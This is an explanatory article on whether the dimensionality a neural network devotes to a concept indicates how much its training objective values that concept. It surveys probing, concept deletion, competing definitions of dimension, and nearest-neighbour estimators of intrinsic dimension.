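# Does the dimensionality a network devotes to a concept reveal what its training objective values?

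## The question and the argument behind it

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the program performs its task well. At each layer, the network computes a list of intermediate numbers called activations. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies the insides of trained networks, have found that many properties that have everyday names leave identifiable traces in the activations, such as the gender of a person in a text, the tense of a verb, or the direction in which a ball rolls across a video. Some of these traces take up more room than others. The room a property takes up might indicate how much the training procedure rewarded the network for keeping track of it. If it did, an auditor could measure a finished network to find out which properties its training had neglected.

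*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) studied networks that learn from video by filling in hidden parts of it. At a depth of about one third, it reported roughly 20 independent directions that carry information on whether a scene is physically possible, and 40 to 50 that carry the direction of motion. The paper uses these counts to argue about the form in which the networks hold physical information. A reader could also infer that the networks' training values motion direction about twice as much as physical plausibility, but the paper does not draw that conclusion.

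### Activations, subspaces and probes

A layer with *d* units produces *d* numbers for each input. These are the coordinates of a point in the layer's *d*-dimensional activation space. With three units, one input might land at (3, 1, 2) and another at (0, 4, 1). Real layers have hundreds or thousands of units, but the geometry is the same.

A linear subspace is a line, a plane, or a higher-dimensional flat set that passes through the origin. Projecting a point onto a subspace replaces it with the nearest point in the subspace. For example, the projection of (3, 1, 2) onto the plane of the first two coordinates is (3, 1, 0). Subtracting the projection from the original point leaves the remainder, (0, 0, 2). Most subspaces of interest are not aligned with the coordinate axes, so projecting onto them takes more than setting some coordinates to zero. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular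 unit vectors that span the subspace, the projection of an activation $h$ is $UU^\top h$ and the remainder is $h - UU^\top h$. To delete a subspace, a researcher keeps only the remainder.

A concept is a property that varies across inputs and that someone can label. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) define it in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* as the set of possible outcomes of a random variable. In one of their experiments, the inputs are short biographies, the network is the language model BERT, and the concepts are gender (two labels) and profession (28 labels). A concept subspace is a linear subspace from which one can read the label.

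*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons to expect a flat subspace to hold a concept. The first is that a typical layer applies a linear function followed by a simple nonlinear one, so a unit in the next layer can pick out any single direction in one step. The second is a well-known result on word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words, in which the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen". The idea that networks represent concepts linearly is a working hypothesis with known exceptions.

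Researchers usually find a concept subspace with a linear probe. They freeze the network, collect activations for labelled inputs, and train a small model that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the activations, $w^\top h + b$. If the probe does well on inputs it has not seen, the activations contain the concept in a form that a linear function can extract. However, part of the probe's score may come from memorizing which words go with which labels. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, correct for this by training a second probe on random labels, one per word type, and subtracting its score from the first probe's.

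Even when a probe genuinely succeeds, it shows only that the information is present. *Which Way Did It Move?* (2026) describes models that answer questions about videos but failed to tell which way things moved, even though a linear probe recovered the direction of motion with 99.8% accuracy from the output of the vision component and 96.5% accuracy from the stage that feeds the language component.

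### What the objective values

Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a language model that predicts the next word, the loss on one word is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that in fact came next. A probability of one half costs 0.69, and a probability of one quarter costs 1.39. The expected loss is the average over the whole distribution of training examples,

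$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big],$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's output for input $x$, $y$ is the right answer and $\ell$ is the loss on one example. The training objective is to make $L$ small.

The value of a concept to the objective is the amount by which the expected loss would rise if the network could not use the concept:

$$V(c) = L_{\text{without } c} - L.$$

This follows a common definition of an input's importance. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, call a feature important if its absence degrades performance. They distinguish between the predictive power that a given model draws from a feature and the power that the best possible model could draw from it. The second notion better suits a question about the objective, since a particular network may have quirks from its training. *A Guide to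 Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) gives a formula that approximates it by subtracting the original model's expected loss from that of a model refitted without the feature.

Refitting a model without a feature is easy when the feature is a column in a spreadsheet. But tense is part of the words themselves, and nobody can remove it from a body of text without changing the rest. Researchers therefore tend to delete the concept from the activations of a trained network. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced this test for language models and found that a model does not necessarily use a property that a probe can read from its activations.

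Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the test with more precise deletion methods. Intact BERT predicted words with 94.1% accuracy. Removing the 45 directions that separate fine-grained parts of speech lowered accuracy to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions lowered it by less than half a point. This is close to a measurement of value, but it uses accuracy instead of loss, and the network had no chance to adapt. The size of the drop can also depend on the deletion method. For grammatical dependencies (labels such as subject and object), accuracy fell by 14.6 points with one method and 7.3 with another.

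Value defined in this way mixes three quantities. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, supply most of the arithmetic. They treat a network as a collection of separate skills and suppose, to begin with, that each prediction depends on at most one of them. Skill $k$ matters for a share $p_k$ of predictions, and on those the average loss is $b_k$ without the skill and $a_k$ with it. Losing the skill then raises the expected loss by $p_k(b_k - a_k)$. If the developers also multiply the loss on those predictions by a weight $w_k$, the value becomes

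$$V_k = w_k \, p_k \, (b_k - a_k).$$

Take two concepts in a language model, gender and tense, with invented numbers:

| Case | Weight in the loss | Share of words affected | Extra loss on those words | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1 | 2% | 1.0 | 0.02 |
| Tense | 1 | 20% | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Gender, weight tripled | 3 | 2% | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| Gender, twice as common in the text | 1 | 4% | 1.0 | 0.04 |

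Gender and tense have the same value because gender matters less often than tense but more each time. Of the three factors, developers write only the weight into the loss function. The share depends on the text they collected, and the extra loss depends on how language works and on what other clues the network has. So "what the objective values" covers the training data as well as the loss formula.

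The same mixture appears in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, which compress a list of features through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. Each feature has an importance, which multiplies its squared error, and a separate probability of being absent. If a network cannot encode a feature, its best output is the feature's average, which gives an expected squared error equal to the feature's variance. Encoding the feature perfectly is therefore worth its importance times its variance. With the distribution they use, the variance is 0.083 for a feature that is always present and 0.031 for one present in a tenth of the inputs, so at equal importance the rarer feature is worth less than half as much.

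In real networks, the values of different concepts do not add up. Michaud and colleagues report that predicting most words seems to draw on several skills. Covert and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which two features are perfectly correlated. Removing either one does not hurt performance, because the other supplies the same information, so both appear to have no value, however much they help together. The value of a concept therefore depends on what other information the network has.

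Value to the objective also differs from what the designers wanted. A company that trains a system to predict clicks may hope that readers will find articles worth their time, but if the loss counts only clicks, a headline's accuracy has value to the objective only as far as it helps predict clicks. Value to the objective is also different from the trained network's goals, if it has any, since two networks could reach the same training loss and behave quite differently in situations that training never covered. The inference from dimensions is about the objective, and extending it to anyone's intentions or the network's goals would take further argument.

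### The four premises

The inference from size to value can be set out as follows.

1. A concept has a definite dimension in a given network.
2. Researchers can estimate that dimension from the network's activations.
3. Training gives more dimensions to concepts of greater value to the objective.
4. Other influences on the number of dimensions are small, or researchers can control for them.

If all four premises hold, a concept's measured dimension indicates its value, at least well enough to rank one concept above another. The argument depends on the fourth premise more than its modest wording suggests. Premise 3 goes from value to dimension, but an auditor needs to infer value from dimension, which works only if little else could have produced the same dimension. The number of labels could also raise it, since telling 28 professions apart generally takes more directions than telling two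 genders apart, whatever the objective rewards.

The first premise is a substantive claim. In *Dimensionality—neuroscience's red herring?*, the neuroscientist Matthew Perich (2026) compares neural activity to a sheet of paper folded into an origami crane, which is two-dimensional along its surface but takes up three dimensions of space. Naowarat and colleagues found that two standard methods identify different subspaces for gender in BERT, and that a probe can decode gender equally well from either.

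A concept is neglected if the objective values it less than it should, and overweighted if the objective values it more than it should. If the inference works, a neglected concept would have too few dimensions for its importance. For example, if a network that summarizes patients' notes had 2 dimensions for drug allergies and 30 for billing codes, an auditor who accepted the four premises would suspect that the objective undervalues allergies. The auditor would need the designers' purposes or some other outside standard to judge how much allergies should matter, because a dimension count doesn't measure that. The count also wouldn't identify the cause. Allergies might have too low a weight in the loss, appear too rarely in the notes, or help little in predicting the summaries the network learned from, and each problem needs a different fix.

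No author appears to have asserted the whole inference. Its parts come from separate literatures on the geometry of neural activity, on probing and deletion, and on how small networks divide limited capacity. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) provides the best support for the third premise. It calculates how a simplified network should divide its dimensions among features. The most important features get a full dimension each, less important ones get a fraction in proportion to their effect on the loss, and the least important get nothing. But no feature can get more than one dimension in this account, so it does not directly explain why one concept would take 20 dimensions and another 50.

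The closest thing to a general statement of the argument comes from its critics. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues describe a "linking assumption" behind many analyses in neuroscience, that the share of variance a signal explains in neural activity is a good proxy for its importance. They dispute this with experiments on artificial networks from an earlier paper. That paper, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), notes that many methods for analysing representations implicitly or explicitly favour high-variance features, and may therefore neglect others that matter to a network's computations. The assumption concerns variance rather than the number of dimensions, but both arguments infer importance from size.

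The engineering paper *Towards Deeper, Lighter and Interpretable Cross Network for CTR Prediction* (2023) comes close to asserting the inference outright, in a narrow setting. It concerns systems that predict clicks on advertisements from fields of data, each with its own table of learned vectors. The paper argues that training leaves a field's importance implicit in its table, and that the table's singular values, which measure how far the vectors spread in each direction, make it explicit. Three fields needed 13, 9 and 4 dimensions to keep 95% of the information. The field that needed 4 had 193,949 distinct entries, while the other two had barely a hundred each, so the number of dimensions did not just follow the number of entries. But the aim was to choose a compact width for each table, and nobody checked the objective against a standard.

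Other work connects concepts to the training objective through measures other than dimensionality. In *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation* (2026), learning increases the network's sensitivity to the factors that matter for its task. Wang and colleagues measure how much of the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss responds to small changes in the activations, falls inside a concept's subspace. They divide this by the share that would fall inside a random subspace of the same dimension, so that a concept doesn't score higher merely because its subspace is larger.

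## What "the dimension of a concept" can mean

Researchers use the word "dimension" for several different quantities, which complicates the first premise, that a concept has a definite dimension in a given network. One set of activations can have dimension 1 on one definition and 6 on another. Jazayeri and Ostojic found that neuroscience studies relied on different notions of dimensionality and lacked a common terminology (*Interpreting neural computations by examining intrinsic and embedding dimensionality of neural activity*, 2021). Jin, Dong and colleagues distinguished five quantities that are called dimension in work on artificial networks (*Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, 2026). The choice of definition also matters for the third premise, because an auditor can't learn about value by measuring a quantity that wouldn't be expected to grow when a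 concept becomes more valuable to the objective.

### Latent variables and intrinsic dimension

A latent variable is a quantity that helps to generate the data without appearing in it directly. A video of a swinging pendulum consists of thousands of pixel values, but two latent variables, the angle and the angular velocity, determine the pendulum's state. Jin and colleagues call the number of latent variables in the rule behind a label its generating dimension. This number does not depend on a network or a loss function, so tripling the weight of the pendulum's motion in the loss would leave it at two.

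Intrinsic dimension, by contrast, describes the activations. It is the smallest number of continuous coordinates needed to locate a point on the set where the activations lie. As *Logit-Based Losses Limit the Effectiveness of Feature Knowledge Distillation* (2025) explains, a circle has intrinsic dimension 1, even though drawing it requires a plane, because from any point on it one can move only clockwise or anticlockwise. The surface of a sphere has intrinsic dimension 2.

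These two numbers should usually agree, for a reason given in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026). The paper treats a concept as the space $\mathcal{Z}$ of its possible values, and its representation as a function $\phi$ that maps each value $z$ to a point $\phi(z)$ in activation space. If $\phi$ is continuous and never maps two values to the same point, then under mild conditions the points form a set with the same topology as $\mathcal{Z}$. An interval becomes a curve, a circle becomes a loop and a rectangle becomes a sheet. These shapes may bend or fold in activation space, but they have the same dimension as $\mathcal{Z}$.

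A concept's own structure sets its intrinsic dimension. Temperature varies along a line and colour takes three coordinates, so colour will have three times the intrinsic dimension of temperature in any network that represents both fully, whatever its training objective rewards. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports curved shapes for several continuously varying concepts in language models and links them to symmetries in the statistics of the training data.

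What the training objective values can still affect a concept's dimensionality if the network represents the concept only in part. If the objective rewards encoding an object's hue but not its brightness, the network might drop brightness and represent colour in fewer than three dimensions. An auditor who knew the concept's full number of latent variables could notice the shortfall. But the objective could not raise the dimensionality above that number, and comparing two concepts would mostly reveal how many latent variables each has by nature.

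Intrinsic dimension is even less useful for concepts with separate labels. If a network assigned one point to each of two genders and one to each of 28 professions, both sets of points would have intrinsic dimension 0, because isolated points don't vary continuously. Real activations scatter around such points, but the scatter comes from differences among the inputs other than the labeled concept.

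"Intrinsic dimension" also has other meanings. In *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, Vielhaben, Blüecher and Strodthoff (2023) use it for a number of principal components, which is a count of flat directions. In *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018) use it for a property of weights. They trained networks whose weights could move only within a random flat slice of the space of all possible weights, and added dimensions to the slice until the network reached 90% of normal performance. A handwritten-digit classifier with 199,210 weights needed about 750 dimensions. That figure counts directions in which training can adjust the weights for the task as a whole. It doesn't measure how many directions of activation space hold any one concept.

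### The days of the week

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the seven days of the week in calendar order around a circle. In an idealized version, day $k$ sits at

$$h_k = \big(\cos(2\pi k/7),\ \sin(2\pi k/7)\big).$$

The circle's intrinsic dimension is 1, because one number, the angle, locates any point on it. Its linear span has dimension 2, because the circle fits in a plane but not on a straight line.

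Engels and colleagues propose a test for whether the circle is one two-dimensional concept or two one-dimensional ones. A representation is reducible if some rotation splits its coordinates into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible, at least roughly, because you can infer little about one from the other. On a circle, a horizontal coordinate of 1 forces the vertical coordinate to 0, and the same is true after any rotation. The weekday circle is therefore a single two-dimensional feature under this definition. "Location" could count as one two-dimensional concept or two one-dimensional concepts, so an auditor's choice of labels would determine which concept looked larger.

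The intrinsic dimension of 1 is also in some doubt, because a model names only seven days and researchers draw the circle through them. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested whether the stretches between the days carry any meaning in Llama-3.1-8B. When they moved an early activation around the ring at constant speed, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. The gaps do not seem to encode time of day, since moving halfway to a neighbouring day shifted the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push off the ring shifted it by one to two hours. In sentences that expressed doubt between two days, the activation moved towards the centre and stayed in line with one of the days.

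They conclude that the model has seven discrete states, one for each day of the week, arranged in a circle. Strictly, seven isolated points have intrinsic dimension 0, and the value of 1 is the dimension of the curve that researchers fitted to them. Either way, the representation spans two dimensions. Days of the week are discrete, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

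Instead of a circle, the seven days could lie along a line, with a span of 1, or at equal distances from one another, with a span of 6. All three arrangements identify the day perfectly.

### Linear span and bent curves

The linear span is the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that holds the set, after subtracting the mean activation. Jazayeri and Ostojic call it the embedding dimension. Modell writes the representation of a concept as

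$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + \dots + u_d f_d(z),$$

where each $u_i$ is a direction in activation space and each $f_i$ is a function of the concept's value. The span is the smallest $d$ for which this works. A unit in the next layer that takes a weighted sum of the activations computes

$$w^\top \phi(z) = (w^\top u_1) f_1(z) + \dots + (w^\top u_d) f_d(z),$$

which is some mixture of the functions $f_1$ to $f_d$. The span therefore counts how many independent functions of the concept the next layer can read in a single step.

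Location shows why it might be useful for a network to represent more functions of a concept than the concept has coordinates. If the activations held only latitude and longitude, a weighted sum of them could only split the country along a straight line, so it could not be high in Colorado and low in every surrounding state. Modell searched the activations of the language model Llama 2-7b for functions of location that a linear probe could predict. After a rotation that made the leading 32 easier to interpret, many of them picked out single states. Location has an intrinsic dimension of 2, but the network's representation of it curves through many more directions.

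A concept with a single coordinate can take up several dimensions in a network's activations. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, decides when to start a new line in text of fixed width. To do so, the model tracks how many characters the current line already has. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and it took six directions to capture 95% of their variance. A linear probe still recovered the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, so an accurate linear probe does not show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

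If the counts lay on a straight line, every weighted sum would rise or fall steadily with the count, so no unit could respond most strongly at 40. Using 150 perpendicular directions would allow any pattern of response but would require 150 dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues describe the rippled curve as the best compromise between using few dimensions and keeping the counts distinguishable.

This is the most plausible way for value to increase a dimension. If telling neighbouring counts apart lowered the loss, extra ripples would be useful. Even then, the dimension of the span would depend on how many different functions help, not on their total value. A concept that greatly lowers the loss through a single weighted sum needs one direction, while a concept that lowers it slightly in each of twelve ways may need twelve. In Haiku, deleting the count's subspace had a large effect only where the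 next token was a line break, and line breaks are a small part of what the model predicts.

By contrast, a network can come to depend heavily on a concept whose intrinsic dimension is only one. *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small network as it learns to predict line breaks. Early in training, deleting the count's subspace did no harm. As a one-dimensional curve for the count formed, the same deletion raised the loss more and more.

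Span also depends on things other than value. Jazayeri and Ostojic propose that intrinsic dimension reflects what a population of neurons encodes, while embedding dimension reflects how the brain processes it. In their example, the activity of mouse neurons that track head direction lies on a ring, so one angle describes it, but the ring twists through many more than two dimensions. They add that a larger embedding dimension makes it easier to read out one variable without interference from others, but one that is too large can harm generalization. An objective that rewards generalization might therefore keep the span of a valuable concept small.

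In artificial networks, a concept's dimension also seems to depend on how the network must compute it. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar compared four ordered quantities, including bracket depth and indentation, in three language models. The models represented a quantity as a one-dimensional curve when they could compute it from the identity of the current token. When they had to combine information across positions or extract meaning, the representations were higher-dimensional or incoherent.

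A layer's nonlinearity can increase the span without any learning. ReLU, a common nonlinearity, replaces negative numbers with zero. The points (−1, 2), (0.5, 0.5) and (2, −1) lie on one line. After ReLU they become (0, 2), (0.5, 0.5) and (2, 0), which do not lie on one line, so the span rises from 1 to 2.

### Weighting directions by variance

In real data, the exact span is nearly useless, because a trace of noise in every direction makes it as large as the layer. Researchers therefore count the directions needed to hold a chosen share of the variance. Jazayeri and Ostojic report that 80% is a common threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues used 95%. The participation ratio, a version of effective rank, avoids the threshold:

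$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

Here the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix, which give the variance along each principal direction. The ratio is $k$ if $k$ directions have equal variance and the rest have none, and it is close to 1 if one direction has nearly all the variance.

The measures can disagree widely about a single curve. Let $t$ run evenly around a circle, and let the activations be

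$$h(t) = \left(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \tfrac12\cos 2t,\ \tfrac12\sin 2t,\ \tfrac14\cos 3t,\ \tfrac14\sin 3t\right).$$

One number, $t$, locates every point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. The variances along the six axes are proportional to 1, 1, ¼, ¼, 1/16 and 1/16, which gives a participation ratio of 2.625² / 2.133, or about 3.2. It takes three directions to capture 80% of the variance and four to capture 95%, and the points span all six dimensions. The dimension is therefore 1, 3, 3.2, 4 or 6, depending on the definition.

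If the training objective values a concept more, the concept's participation ratio could rise or fall. For example, a circle has equal variance along two axes and a ratio of 2. If one axis becomes more useful and training stretches it to three times its length, the variances are in the proportion 9 to 1. The concept has become more prominent, but its effective rank, as measured by the ratio, has fallen to 100/82, or about 1.2.

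Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics from high-dimensional observations*, tested what happens when a network has more dimensions than a concept needs. They trained networks on simulated pendulum videos to turn each pair of consecutive frames into a short list of numbers. The objective favored lists that were informative about the list computed one frame later, and weakly penalized complexity. One number was too few to represent the pendulum's state. With two, the predictive information reached its maximum, and adding more numbers did not measurably increase it.

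They then gave the network eight numbers. Two estimators based on distances between neighbouring points gave an intrinsic dimension of about 2. The participation ratio was slightly higher, which they attribute to the curvature of the surface. Two principal components captured about 90% of the variance, but a linear projection onto them did not reproduce the expected ring because the network encoded the angle nonlinearly.

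The six spare coordinates did help. Over ten training runs, a simple probe's error in estimating the pendulum's angle averaged 15.8 degrees with two coordinates and 0.2 degrees with eight, mainly because some of the two-coordinate runs turned out badly. The objective had almost nothing to reward except the pendulum's motion, and the network had coordinates to spare. If training gave extra intrinsic dimensions to whatever the objective rewarded, they should have appeared here. Still, this was one simulated system with very simple dynamics.

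Variance share uses the same raw material for a different purpose. It is the fraction of all the variance in the activations that comes from differences between the averages for each value of the concept:

$$\mathrm{VS}(c) = \frac{\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}\big(\mathbb{E}[h \mid c]\big)}{\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(h)},$$

where tr, the trace, adds up the variances along all the axes. Take a yes/no concept whose two answers are equally common and whose average activations lie 2 units apart. The gap contributes a variance of 1. If everything else contributes 99, the share is 1%. Widening the gap to 6 raises the contribution to 9 and the share to about 8%, while the number of directions between the two averages stays at one. Value might plausibly act in this way, by making a signal larger without adding dimensions to it.

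Variance share also depends on the inputs. When Gupta and colleagues used sentences that varied both the clock time and the day, the first principal component mostly reflected clock time, and the second and third reflected the day. Had they held the clock time fixed, the day would have accounted for a larger share of the variance in the same network.

A concept's importance can also be measured without counting its dimensions. Vielhaben and colleagues define a concept as a subspace and score its relevance by how much the part of the activation inside that subspace adds to the network's output. Two concepts with the same number of dimensions can differ greatly in relevance.

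### Dimensions that depend on a label

The remaining definitions start from a label $Y$ and ask how much of the activation $h$ bears on it. Jin and colleagues define the sufficient linear dimension as the smallest $r$ for which some matrix $B$ with $r$ columns satisfies

$$Y \perp h \mid B^\top h.$$

In words, these $r$ weighted sums of the activations contain all the information that the full activation has about the label. The guarding rank is the smallest rank of $I - T$ for which no probe in a stated class does better than a set baseline on the edited activation $Th$. It counts how many directions an edit must change to hide the concept from these probes.

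For a yes/no concept, linear algebra limits the answer. Code the label as 0 or 1, let $p$ be the share of ones, and let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the average activations for the two answers. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(h, Y) = p(1-p)(\mu_1 - \mu_0).$$

The right-hand side is a single vector, the mean difference. Once an edit removes that direction, a linear probe fitted by least squares can do no better than guessing the average label. The guarding rank against such probes is therefore at most 1, however much the concept matters. A larger loss weight might lengthen the mean difference, but it can't add a second direction. With $k$ labels, the differences between the labels' mean vectors span at most $k-1$ directions, so 28 professions can take up to 27 directions.

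Take, for example, the comparison between drug allergies and billing codes. If the notes record allergies only as present or absent, allergies get one direction on this measure, while 31 billing codes can get 30. The labelling scheme would produce this gap even if the objective valued allergies far more.

The dimension also depends on the class of probes. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, each equally likely to be positive or negative, and the answer is "yes" when their signs agree. Working out the answer requires both coordinates, so the sufficient linear dimension is 2. But both answers have the same average activation, so a least-squares linear probe fails even before anything is deleted, and the guarding rank against such probes is 0. Against every possible probe it is 1, because after either coordinate is deleted, the other gives no information about the answer.

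Neither number has to match the erasure count, which depends on the procedure of repeatedly fitting and deleting probes. All these counts also differ from capacity, the share of a single dimension that a feature gets.

Suppose that a concept becomes more valuable to the objective, while its own structure and its labels stay the same:

| Quantity | What it counts | Should more value make it larger? |
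|---|---|---|
| Latent variables | Variables that generate the concept | No; the concept's structure fixes the number |
| Intrinsic dimension | Coordinates needed locally on the set of activations | Only up to the number of latent variables, if the network had dropped some |
| Linear span | Flat directions needed to hold the set | Yes, if the loss falls when the next layer can read more functions of the concept |
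| Participation ratio | Directions, weighted by variance | Either way; stretching one direction lowers it and evening them out raises it |
| Sufficient linear dimension | Weighted sums that hold all the information about the label | Not in general; it depends on how the label relates to the activations |
| Guarding rank | Directions an edit must change to hide the label | Not beyond 1 for a yes/no label and least-squares linear probes, or beyond *k* − 1 for *k* labels |
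| Variance share | Fraction of variance predictable from the concept | Possibly, but it measures the strength of a signal and depends on the inputs |

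## Estimating intrinsic dimension from distances between activations

The second premise is that researchers can estimate a concept's dimension from a network's activations. Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point locally on the set where the activations lie. It is hard to estimate because nobody has an equation for that set. Researchers have to infer the dimension from the distances between a few hundred or a few thousand points on it.

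### From distances to a dimension

The volume of a ball grows with its radius at a rate that depends on the dimension. Doubling the radius doubles the volume on a line, quadruples it on a plane and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten dimensions. Most of a ten-dimensional ball's volume is therefore close to its edge, and a point's nearest neighbours tend to lie at almost the same distance from it, while on a line their distances differ much more.

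Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, used this fact to build an estimator called TwoNN, which needs only two distances per point. Let $r_1$ be the distance from an activation to its nearest neighbour, $r_2$ the distance to its second nearest, and $\mu = r_2/r_1$ their ratio. Suppose that the points lie on a $d$-dimensional set and that their density is constant out to $r_2$. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The ratio exceeds some number $t$ only if the nearest neighbour lies within $r_2/t$ of the centre, and that smaller ball has a fraction $t^{-d}$ of the volume. So

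$$P(\mu > t) = t^{-d}.$$

This is a power law whose exponent is the dimension. The law does not depend on the density, so it holds even if the points are crowded in one region and sparse in another, provided that the density changes little within each small neighbourhood.

The logarithm of the ratio follows an exponential distribution with mean $1/d$. The average log ratio over $N$ points therefore estimates $1/d$, and turning it upside down gives

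$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln \mu_i}.$$

Suppose five activations have ratios of 1.2, 1.4, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.6. The logarithms are 0.182, 0.336, 0.405, 0.642 and 0.956, which add up to 2.52, so the estimate is 5/2.52, or about 2. With so few points, the 95% confidence interval is wide, running from about 0.6 to 4.1. *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2022) replaces $N$ with $N-1$ to remove a slight upward bias. That lowers the estimate to 1.6 here but would make no visible difference with thousands of points.

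Facco and colleagues originally fitted a straight line to the distribution of the ratios instead of averaging their logarithms. They also discarded the largest 10% of ratios, because a few outliers can ruin the fit. With 2,500 points, the method gave an estimated dimension of 2.01 for a sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. For a 20-dimensional cloud with many far-flung points, it gave 6.05 before they discarded the largest ratios and 22.16 afterwards.

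An older estimator uses more neighbours. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, take the distances $T_1, \dots, T_k$ from a point $x$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours and compute

$$\hat d_k(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1} \ln\frac{T_k(x)}{T_j(x)}\right]^{-1}.$$

They average the estimates over all points and over values of $k$ from 10 to 20. Later users often average the reciprocals instead, which fits the underlying theory better. With that change and $k = 2$, the formula becomes TwoNN.

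Gride, the estimator that Denti and colleagues introduced, compares two neighbours that are further out, usually the $n$th and the $2n$th. If $\mu$ is now the ratio of those two distances, its probability density is

$$f(\mu) = \frac{d\,(\mu^d - 1)^{n-1}}{B(n,n)\,\mu^{(2n-1)d+1}}, \qquad \mu > 1,$$

where $B$ is the Beta function, a standard normalizing constant. Setting $n = 1$ gives back the TwoNN power law. For larger $n$ there is no simple formula for the best $d$, so a computer searches for the value that makes the observed ratios most probable. By repeating the search for $n = 1, 2, 4, 8$ and so on, a researcher gets a dimension for each size of neighbourhood.

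### Where the estimates go wrong

The estimator underestimates the dimension when it is high. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) gives the average ratio under the power law as $d/(d-1)$. This is 2 in two dimensions, 1.11 in ten and 1.01 in a hundred, so the estimator must rely on ever smaller differences. The number of points needed to fill the set evenly also grows exponentially with the dimension. Placing two points along each axis takes about a million points in 20 dimensions. With fewer points, even the nearest neighbours are far away, and the assumption of constant density fails.

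Researchers therefore often treat the estimates as lower bounds. Levina and Bickel considered correcting the bias with simulated data of known dimension, but concluded that this would not solve the problem, because the bias also depends on how the points are distributed.

Noise usually pushes the estimate up. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points along a spiral, which has intrinsic dimension 1, and added random noise in all three dimensions. TwoNN gave 2.99 because, at the scale of nearest-neighbour distances, the noisy points filled a volume instead of following the curve. More data can make this worse. When Facco and colleagues added slight noise to a flat sheet, samples of about 1,000 points gave the correct estimate of 2, but larger samples gave higher estimates because neighbours were close enough for the noise to matter.

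Wider neighbourhoods reduce the effect of noise, but a researcher has to decide how wide to make them. On the noisy spiral, Gride gave 2.70 when it compared the 100th and 200th neighbours, 1.56 for the 250th and 500th, and 1.00 for the 750th and 1,500th. The true dimension is 1, but someone who didn't already know that might not have chosen the widest scale. In another test by Denti and colleagues, on cubes of two to ten dimensions, the estimates fell towards 1 as the neighbourhoods approached the size of the whole dataset, whatever the true dimension was. An estimate of 1 at a very wide scale could therefore reflect either a curve or this bias. The usual advice is to look for a plateau, a range of scales over which the estimate stays steady.

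Estimates from real images can be hard to judge. Levina and Bickel analysed 481 frames of a video in which a hand rotates along a one-dimensional path. Their estimator gave 3.1, although the path's intrinsic dimension is 1. They considered 3.1 reasonable because several basic views of the hand are needed to represent its poses, but that is a reason to expect a large linear span, not a higher intrinsic dimension. Another estimator they tried gave 3.9 over one range of distances and 19.7 over the range they would normally have used.

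### Estimates that rise where the true dimension cannot

When researchers apply these estimators layer by layer, the estimate often rises in the early layers and falls towards the output. Mabrok (2026), in *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, takes this pattern to reflect the dimension of a real curved surface, which uses 1% to 3% of the available dimensions in six small language models. Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that the estimate for language models peaks in the middle layers. According to Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Cheng's team interpreted the peak as a phase in which the model integrates abstract linguistic information.

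*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) argues that these curves can't be showing intrinsic dimension. The proof relies on most network layers being Lipschitz. A function is Lipschitz if there is a constant $L$ such that it never increases the distance between two points by more than a factor of $L$. Linear layers, ReLU, pooling and normalization are all Lipschitz, and so is any chain of Lipschitz functions.

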